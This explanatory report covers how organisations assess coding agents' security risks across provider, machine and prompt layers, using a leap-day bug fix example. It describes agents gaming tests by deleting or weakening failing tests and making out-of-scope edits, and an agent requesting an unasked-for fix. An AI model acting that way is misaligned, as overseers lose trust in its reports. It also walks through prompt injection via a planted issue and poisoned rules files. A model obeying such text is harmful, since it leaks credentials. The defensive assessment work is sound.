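# How organisations assess the security risks of AI coding agents: provider, machine and prompt

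## What a coding agent is and what a risk assessment decides

A coding agent is a language model connected to software that lets it read files, run commands and change code over many steps. Examples are Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the agent mode of the Cursor editor. A developer describes a task in ordinary words, and the agent works, often on the developer's own computer, until the model produces a final message. An organisation that wants its developers to use such a tool has to decide whether the risk to its code, data and systems is acceptable, and on what conditions. It bases that decision on a security risk assessment.

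One workable way to assess a coding agent is to examine separately the company that supplies it, the machine it runs on, and the text it reads. This split is a working method rather than a published standard, and the same risk can be divided in other ways. Following one task from start to finish is the easiest way to see the reason for this split.

### One bug fix, step by step

Suppose a customer opens issue 123 on a company's code repository, reporting that the billing program crashes on 29 February. A developer starts the agent in the project folder and types "fix issue 123". This request goes first to the harness, the program around the model that assembles its input, offers it tools and carries out its tool calls. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the input that the harness of OpenAI's command-line agent assembles. The harness lists the available tools, including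 one that runs shell commands. It also adds standing instructions for the model, a description of which folders the agent may write to and whether it has network access, any instructions that the company or the developer keeps in files, the name of the current folder and, last, the developer's request.

The harness sends all of this to the provider's server, which adds a system message, converts the text into tokens (integers that stand for pieces of text) and runs the model on them. The model replies with either a message to the user, which ends the turn, or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a particular command in a particular folder. Because the model only outputs text and cannot act directly on the developer's machine, the harness executes the request.

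In the bug fix, the first tool call might fetch the text of issue 123. The harness runs the command, appends the output, including the customer's report, to the input and queries the model again. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives a typical sequence for a request to fix failing tests: run the tests, read the error, search for the relevant source files, read them, edit them and run the tests again. Each step repeats the loop, and Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn. Codex resends the growing conversation with every request instead of relying on the server to store it, partly to support customers who have chosen zero data retention, under which OpenAI does not store their data.

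The provider layer begins where the request leaves for the model and ends where the reply comes back. It covers what the suppliers of the model and the harness receive, what they can do, and what they promise. During the bug fix, the model's supplier receives the issue, the error output, the parts of source files that the agent reads, and anything else that a command prints. The harness runs on the company's own computer, but as a product it also belongs in this layer because its maker decides how it behaves and when it changes. Codex can send its requests to any server with a compatible interface, so the harness and the model may come from different companies, in which case there are two suppliers to assess.

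The machine layer begins when the harness executes a tool call and ends when the harness receives the output. It consists of the computer, accounts, credentials and network that the agent can reach while it runs, which is usually far more than the project folder. If the developer's terminal can log in to the billing database, so can a command that the model requests. A sandbox enforces limits on the files, processes and network addresses the agent can reach, but the assessor has to check which tools it covers. The Codex sandbox covers only Codex's own shell tool. It does not cover MCP servers, the programs that give an agent extra tools or data through the Model Context Protocol, so they have to enforce their own limits.

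Some agents run in the supplier's cloud. The machine layer still exists there, but evidence about it has to come from the supplier. That layer can also fail. Infosecurity Magazine's *How Security Leaders Can Safeguard Against Vibe Coding Security Risks* reports that in March 2026 BeyondTrust's Phantom Labs found a critical flaw in the Codex cloud environment that exposed credentials for GitHub, the code-hosting service.

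The prompt layer is all text that enters the model's input, whoever wrote it. In this task, the text comes from at least five parties: the provider, the maker of the harness, the company, the developer, and the customer who opened the issue, who may be a stranger to everyone at the company. Codex gives each message a role that tells the model how much weight to give its content, but the role doesn't enforce that weighting. The *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, uses almost the same request to illustrate the danger. An attacker opens an issue containing hidden instructions, a developer asks the agent to fix the issue, and the agent follows the instructions as if the developer had given them. This is called indirect prompt injection, and its success rate depends heavily on the model and the harness.

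### How an agent differs from code completion

Earlier coding assistants mostly proposed the rest of a line that the developer had started typing, and nothing happened until the developer accepted it. Anthropic says that inline assistants see only the current file, whereas Claude Code works across the whole project and can run any command that the developer could run from the same terminal. Gumbley and Ryan, in *Coding Assistants Threaten the Software Supply Chain*, add that developers need elevated privileges to do their jobs, so an agent under an attacker's influence can get from one laptop to production, the live systems that customers depend on.

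This changes which safeguards work. The UK government's *AI Insights* guidance on coding assistants, last updated in December 2025, covers completion and chat tools, and much of it depends on people reading the output. Developers should commit only code they understand, and a colleague should review every merge into the main branch. These are good rules for agents too, but the review happens after the agent has acted. If the agent has already sent a password to an outside server while fixing the leap-day bug, the colleague who reviews the four-line patch will see nothing wrong in it. Undoing the agent's work later is also only a partial safeguard. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, so the developer can reverse the edits, but Anthropic warns that no such copy exists for actions on remote databases or deployments.

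That leaves approval of each step before it runs, which is weak in practice. Claude Code originally asked by default before each command or edit. Anthropic acknowledges in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that this led to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts and that 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the prompts. The company also hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

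These figures come from a vendor's post promoting an alternative, an automated classifier that blocks risky actions. The post reports that the classifier stopped 89% of the same commands. The 97% proves little by itself, because most prompts concern harmless commands. The testers worked in a throwaway environment with nothing of their own at risk, which probably made them less careful than a developer at work. Even so, OWASP also reports that many developers let their agents run with automatic acceptance and full permissions. Recent versions of Claude Code use the classifier instead of human prompts by default in interactive terminal sessions. An assessor who assumes that a person checks each command will therefore be wrong about many users.

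### The vocabulary of risk

Before an organisation can assess "prompt injection" as a risk, it has to write a statement of cause and effect that names what would happen, to which asset, and with what loss. *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management* (2025), from the US standards institute NIST, makes this point using floods as an example. For the bug fix, one such statement would be "If an outsider plants instructions in issue 123, the agent could read the developer's cloud key and send it to an outside address, which would expose customers' billing records." The terms in the table all refer to that scenario.

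| Term | Meaning | In the bug fix |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Threat | An event or circumstance that could harm the organisation | An outsider hides instructions for the agent in issue 123. |
| Likelihood | The chance that the harmful event happens in a given period | The company estimates a 2% chance per year that such an attack succeeds. |
| Impact | The size of the harm if it does | Whoever holds the stolen key can read every customer's billing records. |
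| Control | A measure that lowers the likelihood or the impact | The company removes the cloud key from the machine before the agent starts. |
| Inherent risk | The risk before any controls | The agent reads any issue, holds the key and runs commands without approval. |
| Residual risk | The risk that remains once the stated controls are in place | The key is gone, but planted instructions could still make the agent leak source code. |
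| Risk owner | The named person with authority to accept a residual risk | The head of billing signs a statement that a possible leak of source code is tolerable. |

NIST calculates exposure as likelihood multiplied by impact. To use invented numbers, a 2% yearly chance of a £1 million loss is an exposure of £20,000 a year. If removing the key cuts the worst loss to £100,000, the exposure falls to £2,000 a year, although the attack is as likely as before. Accepting issues only from staff would lower the likelihood instead. NIST prefers numerical estimates but accepts descriptors such as low, medium and high where the data don't allow them. Because coding agents are so new, many organisations will have little incident data of their own and will have to start with the descriptors.

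One definition in the *residual risk* entry of NIST's online glossary counts only the risk that remains after an organisation has documented and performed its responses. A network rule planned for next month therefore does not reduce residual risk today. Inherent risk corresponds closely to what the glossary calls *total risk*, the potential for harm if nobody takes any mitigating action.

### Allow, allow on conditions, or refuse

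The risk owner decides separately for each use of the agent whether to allow it, allow it on conditions, or refuse it. The company might allow the agent to work on a public code library, on a disposable machine that holds no credentials. For the billing program, it might require a business contract with the supplier, keep production keys off the machine, and have a member of staff read issues from outsiders before the agent receives them. It might refuse the agent where a team develops, maintains and deploys a live service from a single environment. According to *AI Insights*, even an ordinary coding assistant may bring unacceptable risk there. Cyber Compliance Watch lists the standard risk management options as acceptance, mitigation, transfer and avoidance. The three decisions correspond to acceptance, mitigation and avoidance, while transfer, for instance through insurance, can be one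 of the conditions.

Refusing to use coding agents also carries risk. *AI Insights* warns senior leaders that prohibiting or delaying these tools may reduce productivity, damage developers' goodwill and lead to "unsanctioned shadow IT", meaning use that the organisation has not approved and does not monitor. NIST likewise asks organisations to include the risk of failing to pursue an opportunity when they identify their risks.

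Unsanctioned use tends to be riskier at every layer. A developer who works around a ban will probably use a personal account. *AI Insights* says most proprietary assistants on free or personal licences record prompts and responses to train their provider's models. The agent will run with whatever access the developer's laptop has. Nobody will have checked which MCP servers are attached or whose text the agent reads, and there may be no log if something goes wrong.

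Whether a ban still reduces the total risk depends on how many people ignore it. Suppose a share *p* of developers would keep using an uncontrolled agent under a ban, with an expected yearly loss of *U* each, and a share *q* would use an approved agent under conditions, with an expected yearly loss of *C* each. The ban gives the lower expected loss only if *p* × *U* is less than *q* × *C*. If the conditions cut the loss per user to a tenth and every developer takes up the approved agent, more than nine in ten developers must obey the ban for it to give the lower loss. This comparison slightly understates the loss under the conditional option, because some developers will ignore the conditions too. It also leaves out the value of the work the agent would have done, which would make the ban less favourable.

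*p* is hard to estimate, and *AI Insights* gives no figure for it. General usage is high: Infosecurity Magazine cites research by Laura Tacho, published in February 2026, in which 92.6% of developers used an AI coding assistant at least once a month and roughly 75% used one weekly. Anthropic reports that the share of GitHub projects with active coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025. These figures don't separate approved use from forbidden use, so they show that the temptation is widespread but not how many people give in to it. An organisation can reduce *p* much more by blocking the providers' addresses and controlling what people install than by only stating a ban in a policy document.

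### Why the layers need separate examination

An assessor can answer most questions about the provider from the contract, the data retention terms and outside auditors' reports. Tests on a laptop can't show how long the provider keeps a prompt. For the machine, the best evidence comes from opening a session with the agent's own permissions and trying to read the cloud key or reach an outside address. For the prompt layer, the assessor needs a list of every source of text the agent reads and who can write to each one, and the results of test attacks.

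Like the evidence, the controls differ by layer, and one layer's controls seldom make up for a gap in another. If planted instructions tell the agent to send the cloud key to a stranger, the provider's agreement to retain no data will not stop it. Even a well-built sandbox cannot prevent the provider from keeping source code that the agent legitimately sends to the model. OWASP gives separate advice for each layer. It recommends excluding sensitive files from what goes to the provider, running the agent in a container or virtual machine with short-lived credentials and restricted network access, and treating issues, comments and documentation as untrusted input.

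Different people usually know the answers, too. *AI Insights* tells developers to ask commercial colleagues about procurement and policy compliance, and to ask information assurance staff, who check that systems handle data securely, whether a given use is feasible. Neither group is likely to know which credentials are on a developer's laptop, but whoever administers the machines and accounts should. The development team knows whether strangers can open issues on the billing repository and which instruction files the agent loads. If the company just asks them all whether the agent is safe, each can answer truthfully about one part without anyone moving the cloud key.

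A single attack can cross these boundaries. The attack on issue 123, for example, enters as text and does its damage through the machine's access. The organisation therefore has to combine the three results before the risk owner can accept any risk.

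## Ways of dividing the risk, and what each leaves out

Several published assessments come close to dividing a coding agent's risk into provider, machine and prompt, but none seems to use exactly that division. The closest is *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 142 studies. Vibe coding means building software mainly by describing it to an AI in ordinary language. The survey marks five trust boundaries, points where one part of the system has to rely on data or actions from another. These are between developer and agent, agent and model, agent and tools, local machine and cloud, and agent and the outside packages it pulls in.

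Jha and colleagues also sort 21 threats into nine classes. One class covers manipulated input and another covers threats to the model and its hosting platform, which is close to the division between prompt and provider. The platform class includes leaks between customers. They cite an audit that found seven commercial providers sharing prompt caches between users. These caches store earlier work to save computation. A shared cache may reveal something about another customer's prompts, and no setting on the developer's laptop would prevent that.

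Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) lists four components: the model, the harness, the tools, and the environment in which the agent runs. The tools and environment make up most of the machine layer. The model and harness come from the provider, although Anthropic also counts a customer's own instructions as part of the harness. No component covers what the provider does with the data it receives. Backslash Security, a security vendor, presents the four as a shared responsibility model in which each layer has a different owner. Anthropic's post doesn't assign owners, so a customer who expects Anthropic to be responsible for a layer will have to find that commitment in the contract.

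Security vendors often divide the risk into three layers, but they choose different ones. Okta's are model security, agent identity and data authorization; Knostic's are environment, permissions and behaviour; and Salt Security's are the "brain" (the model), the "hands" and the "action layer". Okta and Salt Security both put prompt injection in the model layer. This directs attention to better models and filters, which matter, but an assessor also needs to know whether strangers can write issues in the repository, which doesn't depend on the model.

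Another approach is to classify risks by how things go wrong. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five other government agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes five kinds of risk: privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structural and accountability. These categories overlap. In one scenario, an agent that installs security patches also deletes the firewall logs because a malicious insider asked it to. The agencies classify this as a behaviour risk, but they explain that the agent was able to delete the logs because it had broad write access, which is a privilege risk. In the three-layer split, the insider's request belongs to the prompt layer and the write access to the machine layer, and each has its own remedy.

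Another approach is to rate products. In *The AIRQ Report*, the security vendor Adversa AI scored 100 agents in June 2026 on attack surface, blast radius (the most damage an agent could do with the access it has) and defence controls (Vaughan, 2026). Only 11% combined high capability with strong defences. Such a rating can help an organisation choose between products, but it can't reflect a cloud key somebody left on a particular laptop.

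### Four alternatives, applied to the same bug fix

The shortest of the main alternatives is by Clinton (2026), in *Zero risk isn't the job*. Jason Clinton is Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, and his team asks four questions about each proposed use of an agent. For the leap-day bug, the answers would be roughly these:

1. *What untrusted content does it take in?* Issue 123, which a customer wrote.
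2. *What actions can it take, and on whose behalf?* Any shell command, under the developer's identity.
3. *What is the blast radius if it is misaligned?* Everything the developer's login can reach, including the billing database. Clinton estimates this as scope multiplied by severity.
4. *What observability is there?* Nobody knows until someone checks whether the logs separate the agent's actions from the developer's and reach the security team.

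The answers lead quickly to conditions for approval, which Clinton says is their purpose. They also reveal most of what the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out.

Clinton goes too far in saying that an agent that takes in no untrusted content has "near zero" agent-specific risk and that the organisation should move quickly. His own third question is about a misaligned agent, which can do damage without any attacker. In his example, an agent that read only internal material later asked a second agent to write a fix that nobody had requested. A coding agent can also delete the wrong table by mistake. The rule works better if it covers only prompt injection, and even then the organisation has to be sure that the agent takes in no untrusted content. A developer may not think of an error message or a package's documentation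 as outside content.

AWS's *Balancing speed and safety*, from Amazon's cloud business, is a framework for the teams that secure an organisation's software. It numbers seven risks in order of severity:

- R001: planted instructions in the text the agent reads
- R002: disclosed data and overly permissive configurations
- R003: uncontrolled changes that reach production
- R004: outdated, vulnerable or invented packages
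- R005: uncontrolled access to outside systems through tools
- R006: incorrect code
- R007: changes beyond the task

Five of the seven (all but R001 and R005) mainly concern what the agent produces.

AWS divides its controls into two "pillars", author-time and build-time. Author-time controls work in the developer's editor, before and just after the agent generates code. They include a file of standing security rules, a reviewed specification that lists which behaviour must not change, and a separate, limited credential for each MCP server. Build-time controls work later, in the automated pipeline that tests and deploys the code.

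AWS notes which risks each control addresses. The only control it lists against R001, the most severe risk, is an AI review of the pull request, the proposed changes that colleagues check before merging. That review happens after the agent has done the work, when the cloud key could already have been stolen. AWS recommends stronger measures where it introduces R001, but a team that worked only from the list of controls would miss them. They include giving an agent that reads outside text read-only access and keeping it separate from the agent that takes trusted actions.

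OWASP starts from a diagram of trust boundaries, with the agent in the middle, surrounded by the developer, the repository content, the model provider, the MCP servers, and the automated build and deployment systems. OWASP also singles out rules files, which hold standing instructions that an agent loads in every session. If an attacker gets one sentence into such a file, the agent may follow it in every later task.

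Vyskočil, Pöschel and Knüpfer (2026) address vendor risks most explicitly, in *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment*. They describe Terok, their open-source tool for running agents in isolation, and name eleven risks, two of which concern the vendor. *Vendor trust* is the risk created by the vendor's ability to read every prompt and file it receives and to run commands on the customer's machine. *Vendor dependency* is the risk that the vendor withdraws the service or raises its price. The remedies for these two risks have little in common. A second vendor or a self-hosted model protects the company if the first vendor withdraws, but it does not protect source code that the first vendor has already received.

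The table places each framework's main concerns in the three layers. The last column contains what doesn't fit in any of them.

| Framework | Provider | Machine | Prompt | Outside the three layers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clinton | None | Actions and identity; blast radius | Untrusted content | Observability |
| AWS | None | R005 | R001 | R002, R003, R004, R006, R007 |
| OWASP | Code and context sent to the model provider | Developer's permissions; MCP servers' access; credentials on build systems | Repository content; rules files; tool descriptions | Invented packages; deleted tests; out-of-scope edits |
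| Vyskočil and colleagues | Vendor trust; vendor dependency | Agent acting as a virus or backdoor; data theft | Prompt injection | Mistakes; hallucination; an agent with harmful aims of its own; malicious generated code; compromised packages; loss of human skill |

Some of these placements are debatable. A compromised package first does damage on the machine where the agent installs it. Vendor trust also partly belongs to the machine layer, because a sandbox limits what the vendor's commands can do.

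### The missing supplier, and who is asking

The three-layer split adds most in the first column. Suppose the company answers Clinton's four questions well: staff read each issue before the agent does, the cloud key is gone, and the logs are complete. But the developer is using a personal account whose terms allow the provider to train on the billing code. None of the four questions covers this, and neither do AWS's seven risks. OWASP comes closer, but most of its advice on this boundary is about what leaves the company, such as logging outgoing requests and using self-hosted tools for highly sensitive code. Its list of threat actors and attack surfaces also omits the provider. An assessor who has to examine the provider separately will at least look at the contract.

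Clinton's questions and the AWS risks both leave out the supplier, and both come from companies that sell coding agents, Anthropic and AWS. OWASP, a non-profit, includes the supplier, as do Jha and colleagues at Newcastle University and Vyskočil and colleagues at a German public research centre. A handful of documents is only weak evidence that sellers avoid questions about themselves, and there are more ordinary explanations for the omissions. The AWS framework is for application security teams, who seldom negotiate with suppliers. Anthropic examines its suppliers through a different process, since Clinton mentions that its compliance staff use agents to read vendors' answers to security questionnaires and to flag changes in the vendors' subcontractors. A company that copies Clinton's four questions without having such a process would leave its suppliers unassessed.

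Clinton also volunteers weaknesses in his products, despite his commercial interest in them. He says that Claude Code is riskier than Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, if the customer doesn't govern Claude Code well, and that Cowork's activity does not yet appear in Anthropic's formal audit logs. His commercial interest may still have influenced which topics he thought of.

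Companies that sell security products have a different incentive, which is to describe the problem in terms of what they sell. Okta sells identity and authorization software, and those are two of the three layers it describes. Knostic recommends lists of permitted commands and sells a tool that blocks unsafe commands. AWS illustrates its framework with its own Kiro editor and pipeline services, but it also names free tools such as Checkov and says the framework works with other products.

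A framework can fairly be judged by whether it names risks that its author's own product can't reduce. The Terok paper promotes its own tool but says plainly that the tool's safeguards solve neither vendor trust nor vendor dependency. AWS meets the standard in part, since it says that neither automated checks nor human reviewers catch everything. An assessor can reasonably use a seller's framework as a list of controls in the seller's area of expertise, but shouldn't treat it as a complete list of risks.

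### Flaws in the code the agent writes

The last column of the table shows a problem with the three-layer split. Suppose the agent stops the leap-day crash by treating 29 February as 1 March, and some customers pay twice for the same day. The provider has kept its promises, the sandbox has held, and nobody has planted any instructions. An assessor would find nothing wrong in any layer, even though the company is overcharging customers.

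Such flaws can arise without an attacker. Jha and colleagues explain that models learn to produce code that runs and satisfies the literal request, while the security requirements usually go unstated. They cite an experiment by Perry and colleagues in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than a control group and believed it to be more secure. Another user study, on C programming, found a smaller effect. Jha and colleagues also cite an audit of 200 vibe-coded applications that found at least one vulnerability in more than 90% of them. Showing that agents do worse than people would require the same audit of comparable applications written by people. The experiments are better evidence on that question, although they tested assistants rather than agents that run their own tests.

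Those tests are not independent evidence either. OWASP warns that agents sometimes make a test suite pass by deleting the failing test, weakening what it checks, or writing a new test that expects the buggy behaviour. Agents also edit files unrelated to the task, and reviewers miss these edits because they are focused on the change they asked for.

AWS's build-time controls are the most developed answer to this omission. After the agent submits its change, the pipeline runs four kinds of scan in sequence:

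1. A search for passwords and keys in the code, which comes first because it is cheapest.
2. An analysis of the source code for known kinds of flaw.
3. A check of outside packages for known vulnerabilities.
4. A check of the files that configure servers and networks.

Each failed scan stops the pipeline, and the organisation sets the thresholds for failure. In its control statement, AWS calls for blocking deployment on any critical or high-severity finding, but in its explanation it calls for blocking only on critical findings and asks for a justification for high-severity ones. A company that adopts the framework has to choose between these two rules.

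The double charge would probably pass all four scans, because nothing about it looks insecure. AWS acknowledges that code can pass every rule-based check and still be wrong, so it adds a second AI model to compare the change with the specification. It recommends a different model from the one that wrote the code, because two sessions of the same model can miss the same errors. This comparison might catch the double charge if the specification says how many days a customer pays for. People then approve the change twice, once after the scans and again before it goes live.

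Human approval depends on reviewers having time to read the changes. AWS says a single agent can open dozens of pull requests in an afternoon. Vyskočil and colleagues conclude from a study by Siddiq and colleagues of more than 33,000 agent-written pull requests that proper review, especially of security, takes more human effort as agents write more code. A company should therefore work out how many changes its reviewers can read properly before it counts their approval as a control. AWS suggests lighter review for routine changes and a second reviewer for sensitive ones, which would include almost anything that affects billing.

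Build-time controls also come too late for some flaws. Models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist, and OWASP says attackers watch for these invented names and register malicious packages under them. If the agent installs one while fixing the bug, the attacker's code can run on the developer's machine before the pipeline starts. Preventing this requires an author-time control, such as a private registry of approved packages or a rule that blocks very new packages.

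An agent with no production credentials can still edit a build script that later runs on a server that has them. The machine layer covers only what the agent can reach while it runs, so an assessor could test the laptop thoroughly and miss this risk. OWASP recommends requiring explicit human approval for any change to files that run automatically during a build or deployment.

The simplest way to fix this division is to keep the three layers and add the agent's output as a separate item. An organisation that already scans and reviews its developers' code will have most of the controls in place. It mainly has to confirm that they cover the agent's changes and can keep up with them.

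### Monitoring

The other omission is Clinton's fourth question, which applies to every layer. An assessor who works through provider, machine and prompt in turn may therefore never ask it. To investigate the theft of the cloud key, the company would need the text of issue 123 as the model received it, the command that read the key, and the network connection that sent the key out, and these may not all be in one log.

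The logs may not exist. Adversa AI's *OpenAI Codex Agent Security Risks* reports that Codex sends structured records of its activity to the customer only if the customer turns the feature on. Clinton says that Claude Code leaves the content of prompts out of its records by default, whereas Claude Cowork includes it. Including prompt content helps an investigation but puts another copy of the source code, and possibly of customers' data, into the logging system. Clinton advises settling any privacy objections before turning the records on.

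Complete logs can still be misleading. In a scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate, an attacker takes over a purchasing agent through a minor tool, then uses the agent to change contracts and approve payments. The audit logs look legitimate because a trusted agent took every action. If an agent has its own identity, separate from the developer's, the logs show which of them acted, but someone still has to notice that the action was unusual for that agent.

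Response speed also matters. Clinton cites a Ponemon Institute report in which organisations took an average of 67 days to contain an incident caused by an insider, and he argues that even a response that takes days is too slow for an agent. In the bug-fix example, fast alerts probably wouldn't stop the key from leaking, but they could let the company cancel it the same day.

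## Assessing the provider

The provider assessment starts with a list of what data leaves the company during a session and who receives it. Most of this data is the conversation with the model, including whatever the agent's commands print. If a failing test prints a real customer's billing record, the provider receives that record.

The harness also sends data that isn't part of this conversation. According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, Claude Code by default sends operational metrics, such as response times and usage patterns, to Anthropic. These metrics contain no code or file paths. It sends error logs to another company, Sentry. Before the agent fetches a web page, Claude Code sends the site's hostname to Anthropic to check it against a blocklist.

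Individual developers can send much more. When a developer runs the feedback command, Anthropic receives the whole conversation, including code, and keeps it for five years. After a satisfaction survey, Claude Code may also ask to share the session's transcript. If the developer agrees, Claude Code removes text that matches known key formats and uploads the rest, which Anthropic keeps for up to six months. A company could negotiate 30-day retention and Anthropic could still keep a copy of its billing code for five years because one developer reported a bug. An administrator can switch off the feedback command and the surveys.

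### When several companies are involved

The recipients change if the company uses the model through a cloud host. The table shows Claude Code's defaults for each route, based on *Data usage* and on Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, a notice about its most capable models.

| Route to the model | Whose systems hold any stored prompts | Metrics, error logs and feedback reports |
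| --- | --- | --- |
| Directly from Anthropic | Anthropic's | On |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic's | Off |
| Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic's | Off |
| Amazon Bedrock | Amazon's | Off |
| Google Cloud | Google's | Off |

When a company buys Claude through Microsoft Foundry, Foundry passes its requests, including any code in them, to Anthropic's infrastructure. Amazon sells Claude in two ways, and only Bedrock keeps stored prompts in Amazon's own systems. On every route, the hostname check and the survey ratings still go to Anthropic unless the customer turns them off. Where metrics are off by default, a platform that runs Claude Code for its customers has been able to turn them on by setting a variable since version 2.1.126.

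If a third company makes the harness, the assessor has to ask whether prompts pass through that company's servers on their way to the model. MCP servers also receive data, and OpenAI warns that this data falls under the retention policy of whoever runs the server. Anthropic reviews connectors before it lists them in its directory but does not audit the security of any MCP server. The assessor can check the list of recipients by running a session behind a proxy that records every address the harness contacts.

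Cloud sessions need a separate entry in the assessment. When the agent runs on a laptop, the provider receives only what the agent reads, whereas Claude Code on the web copies the whole repository to a virtual machine that Anthropic manages. Anthropic also stores the customer's GitHub credentials in encrypted form and gives the virtual machine only a short-lived substitute.

### What the contract allows

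Most of the terms depend on the type of account. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* lets users of Free, Pro and Max accounts choose whether Anthropic trains on their data, including data from Claude Code. Anthropic keeps the data for five years if the user allows training and for 30 days if not. On a personal account, the developer makes this choice even when the code belongs to the company. On business accounts, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI trains on customers' data unless the customer opts in. An assessor should still check whether anyone has opted in, since a single administrator can enrol a whole organisation in Anthropic's data-sharing programme.

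A good business contract protects only the sessions that use the business account. Anthropic offers settings that require Claude Code users to log in to the company's organisation, but these work on machines the company manages, so they do not cover a developer's own laptop.

The two companies' terms on retention look similar at first.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard retention for business customers | 30 days | Up to 30 days in abuse-monitoring logs; some features store data for longer |
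| How to get zero data retention | Anthropic approves and enables it for each organisation | OpenAI approves it, and the customer then applies it to an organisation or project |
| What the provider may keep anyway | Sessions flagged for a policy violation, for up to two years; anything the law requires | Images flagged as possible child abuse material; anything the law requires |

Even under zero data retention, Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers, and some providers' features are not covered. OpenAI's interfaces for hosted agents, stored conversations and files can keep data until the customer deletes it. Anthropic's *API and data retention* also excludes Claude Managed Agents, whose transcripts are not deleted automatically. A company with "zero retention" could therefore have transcripts stored indefinitely because one team chose a different feature. The assessor has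 to check that zero retention covers the exact product and interface that the harness uses.

Data retention can also depend on the model. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began to require 30 days' retention for its Mythos-class models, which include Claude Fable 5, on every platform because, it says, some misuse is visible only across many requests. An attacker might send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, and a filter that examines each one separately could miss the pattern. Anthropic says that no employee can read the stored conversations by default, and that a tamper-proof log records each exception. Eligible enterprise customers can now use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 without Anthropic retaining any data, until it introduces a new programme planned for autumn 2026. Companies with zero retention will then have to keep the data themselves, on their own servers or with particular cloud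 providers. Anthropic states in its documentation that these models require retention "by default", so a customer should get written confirmation that it is exempt.

Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasts the original 30-day rule with OpenAI's policy. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed Private Safety Processing, a system meant to detect patterns across requests without OpenAI keeping the content. But the difference is smaller than the headline suggests, because OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero retention for particular models from particular customers, after written notice. It may then keep their content in encrypted logs that people review only if the law requires it. In cases of severe risk, it may instead keep the content that its classifiers flag and have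 people review it.

Customers have almost no way to check that a provider deletes their data. Anthropic partly addresses this for its Mythos-class models by offering eligible organisations encryption keys that they control and a log of access to their data. Otherwise, customers rely on the contract and whatever an outside auditor has tested.

### Subprocessors and location

A subprocessor is a company that the provider hires and that handles customers' data. OpenAI, for example, uses a Cloudflare service to decrypt requests to its US and European addresses, so Cloudflare's systems handle the prompts in readable form. The assessor should get the full list of subprocessors. Because an approval based on that list doesn't cover subprocessors added later, the assessor should also find out how much notice the provider gives before adding one and whether the customer can object.

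A provider may promise to store data in a region without promising to process it there. OpenAI offers storage in ten regions but lists regional processing only for the United States, Europe (the European Economic Area and Switzerland) and the United Arab Emirates. If a British company selects the United Kingdom, its data is stored there, but OpenAI may process its prompts, and temporarily store them, elsewhere. Neither promise covers what OpenAI calls system data, such as account details, billing information and usage statistics. For models released since 5 March 2026, the regional service costs 10% more. The harness must also send requests to the region's own address, so the assessor should check its configuration as well as the contract.

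### When a court overrides the retention period

Both providers' terms allow them to keep data longer when the law requires it. The best-known example comes from the copyright case that the New York Times and other publishers brought against OpenAI. *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* (Maatman, Donoho and Ryan) describes how a judge ordered OpenAI on 13 May 2025 to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had asked it to delete.

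The order affected some paying customers. In *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands*, OpenAI's chief operating officer, Lightcap (2025), listed those affected as users of ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, and API customers without a zero-retention agreement. The order did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or the zero-retention API.

The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended OpenAI's general duty to preserve new logs on 26 September 2025. OpenAI must still keep the logs it had already preserved, except those of requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It must also keep preserving output from accounts linked to more than 80 listed web domains, most of them apparently news sites. A company that used the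 ordinary API from New York in the summer of 2025 should therefore assume that OpenAI still holds those outputs.

In July 2026 the publishers accused OpenAI of hiding and destroying evidence and asked the judge to impose sanctions, according to *News outlets ask judge to sanction OpenAI in copyright case* (Stanciuc, 2026). *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* (Moreno, 2026) reported in mid-August that OpenAI had urged the judge to refuse and had denied violating a preservation order. The parties still dispute the evidence, so an assessor shouldn't record the publishers' allegations as findings about how OpenAI treats customers' data.

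The case is a good argument for zero retention, because the provider had no data from zero-retention customers to preserve. ChatGPT Enterprise was exempt because the court clarified that the order excluded it, and another court might decide differently. Customers without zero retention can ask for a clause that obliges the provider to tell them about a legal demand for their data whenever the law allows it.

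### What the certificates attest

Suppliers usually answer security questions with certificates. Anthropic, for example, offers customers a SOC 2 Type II report and an ISO 27001 certificate.

In a SOC 2 report, an independent accounting firm assesses a service company's controls using criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Every SOC 2 report covers security, and the company can add availability, confidentiality, processing integrity and privacy. In a Type I report, the auditor assesses whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date. In a Type II report, the auditor also tests whether they worked over a period, usually three months to a year. For instance, the auditor might take a sample of employees who left and check when the provider closed their accounts.

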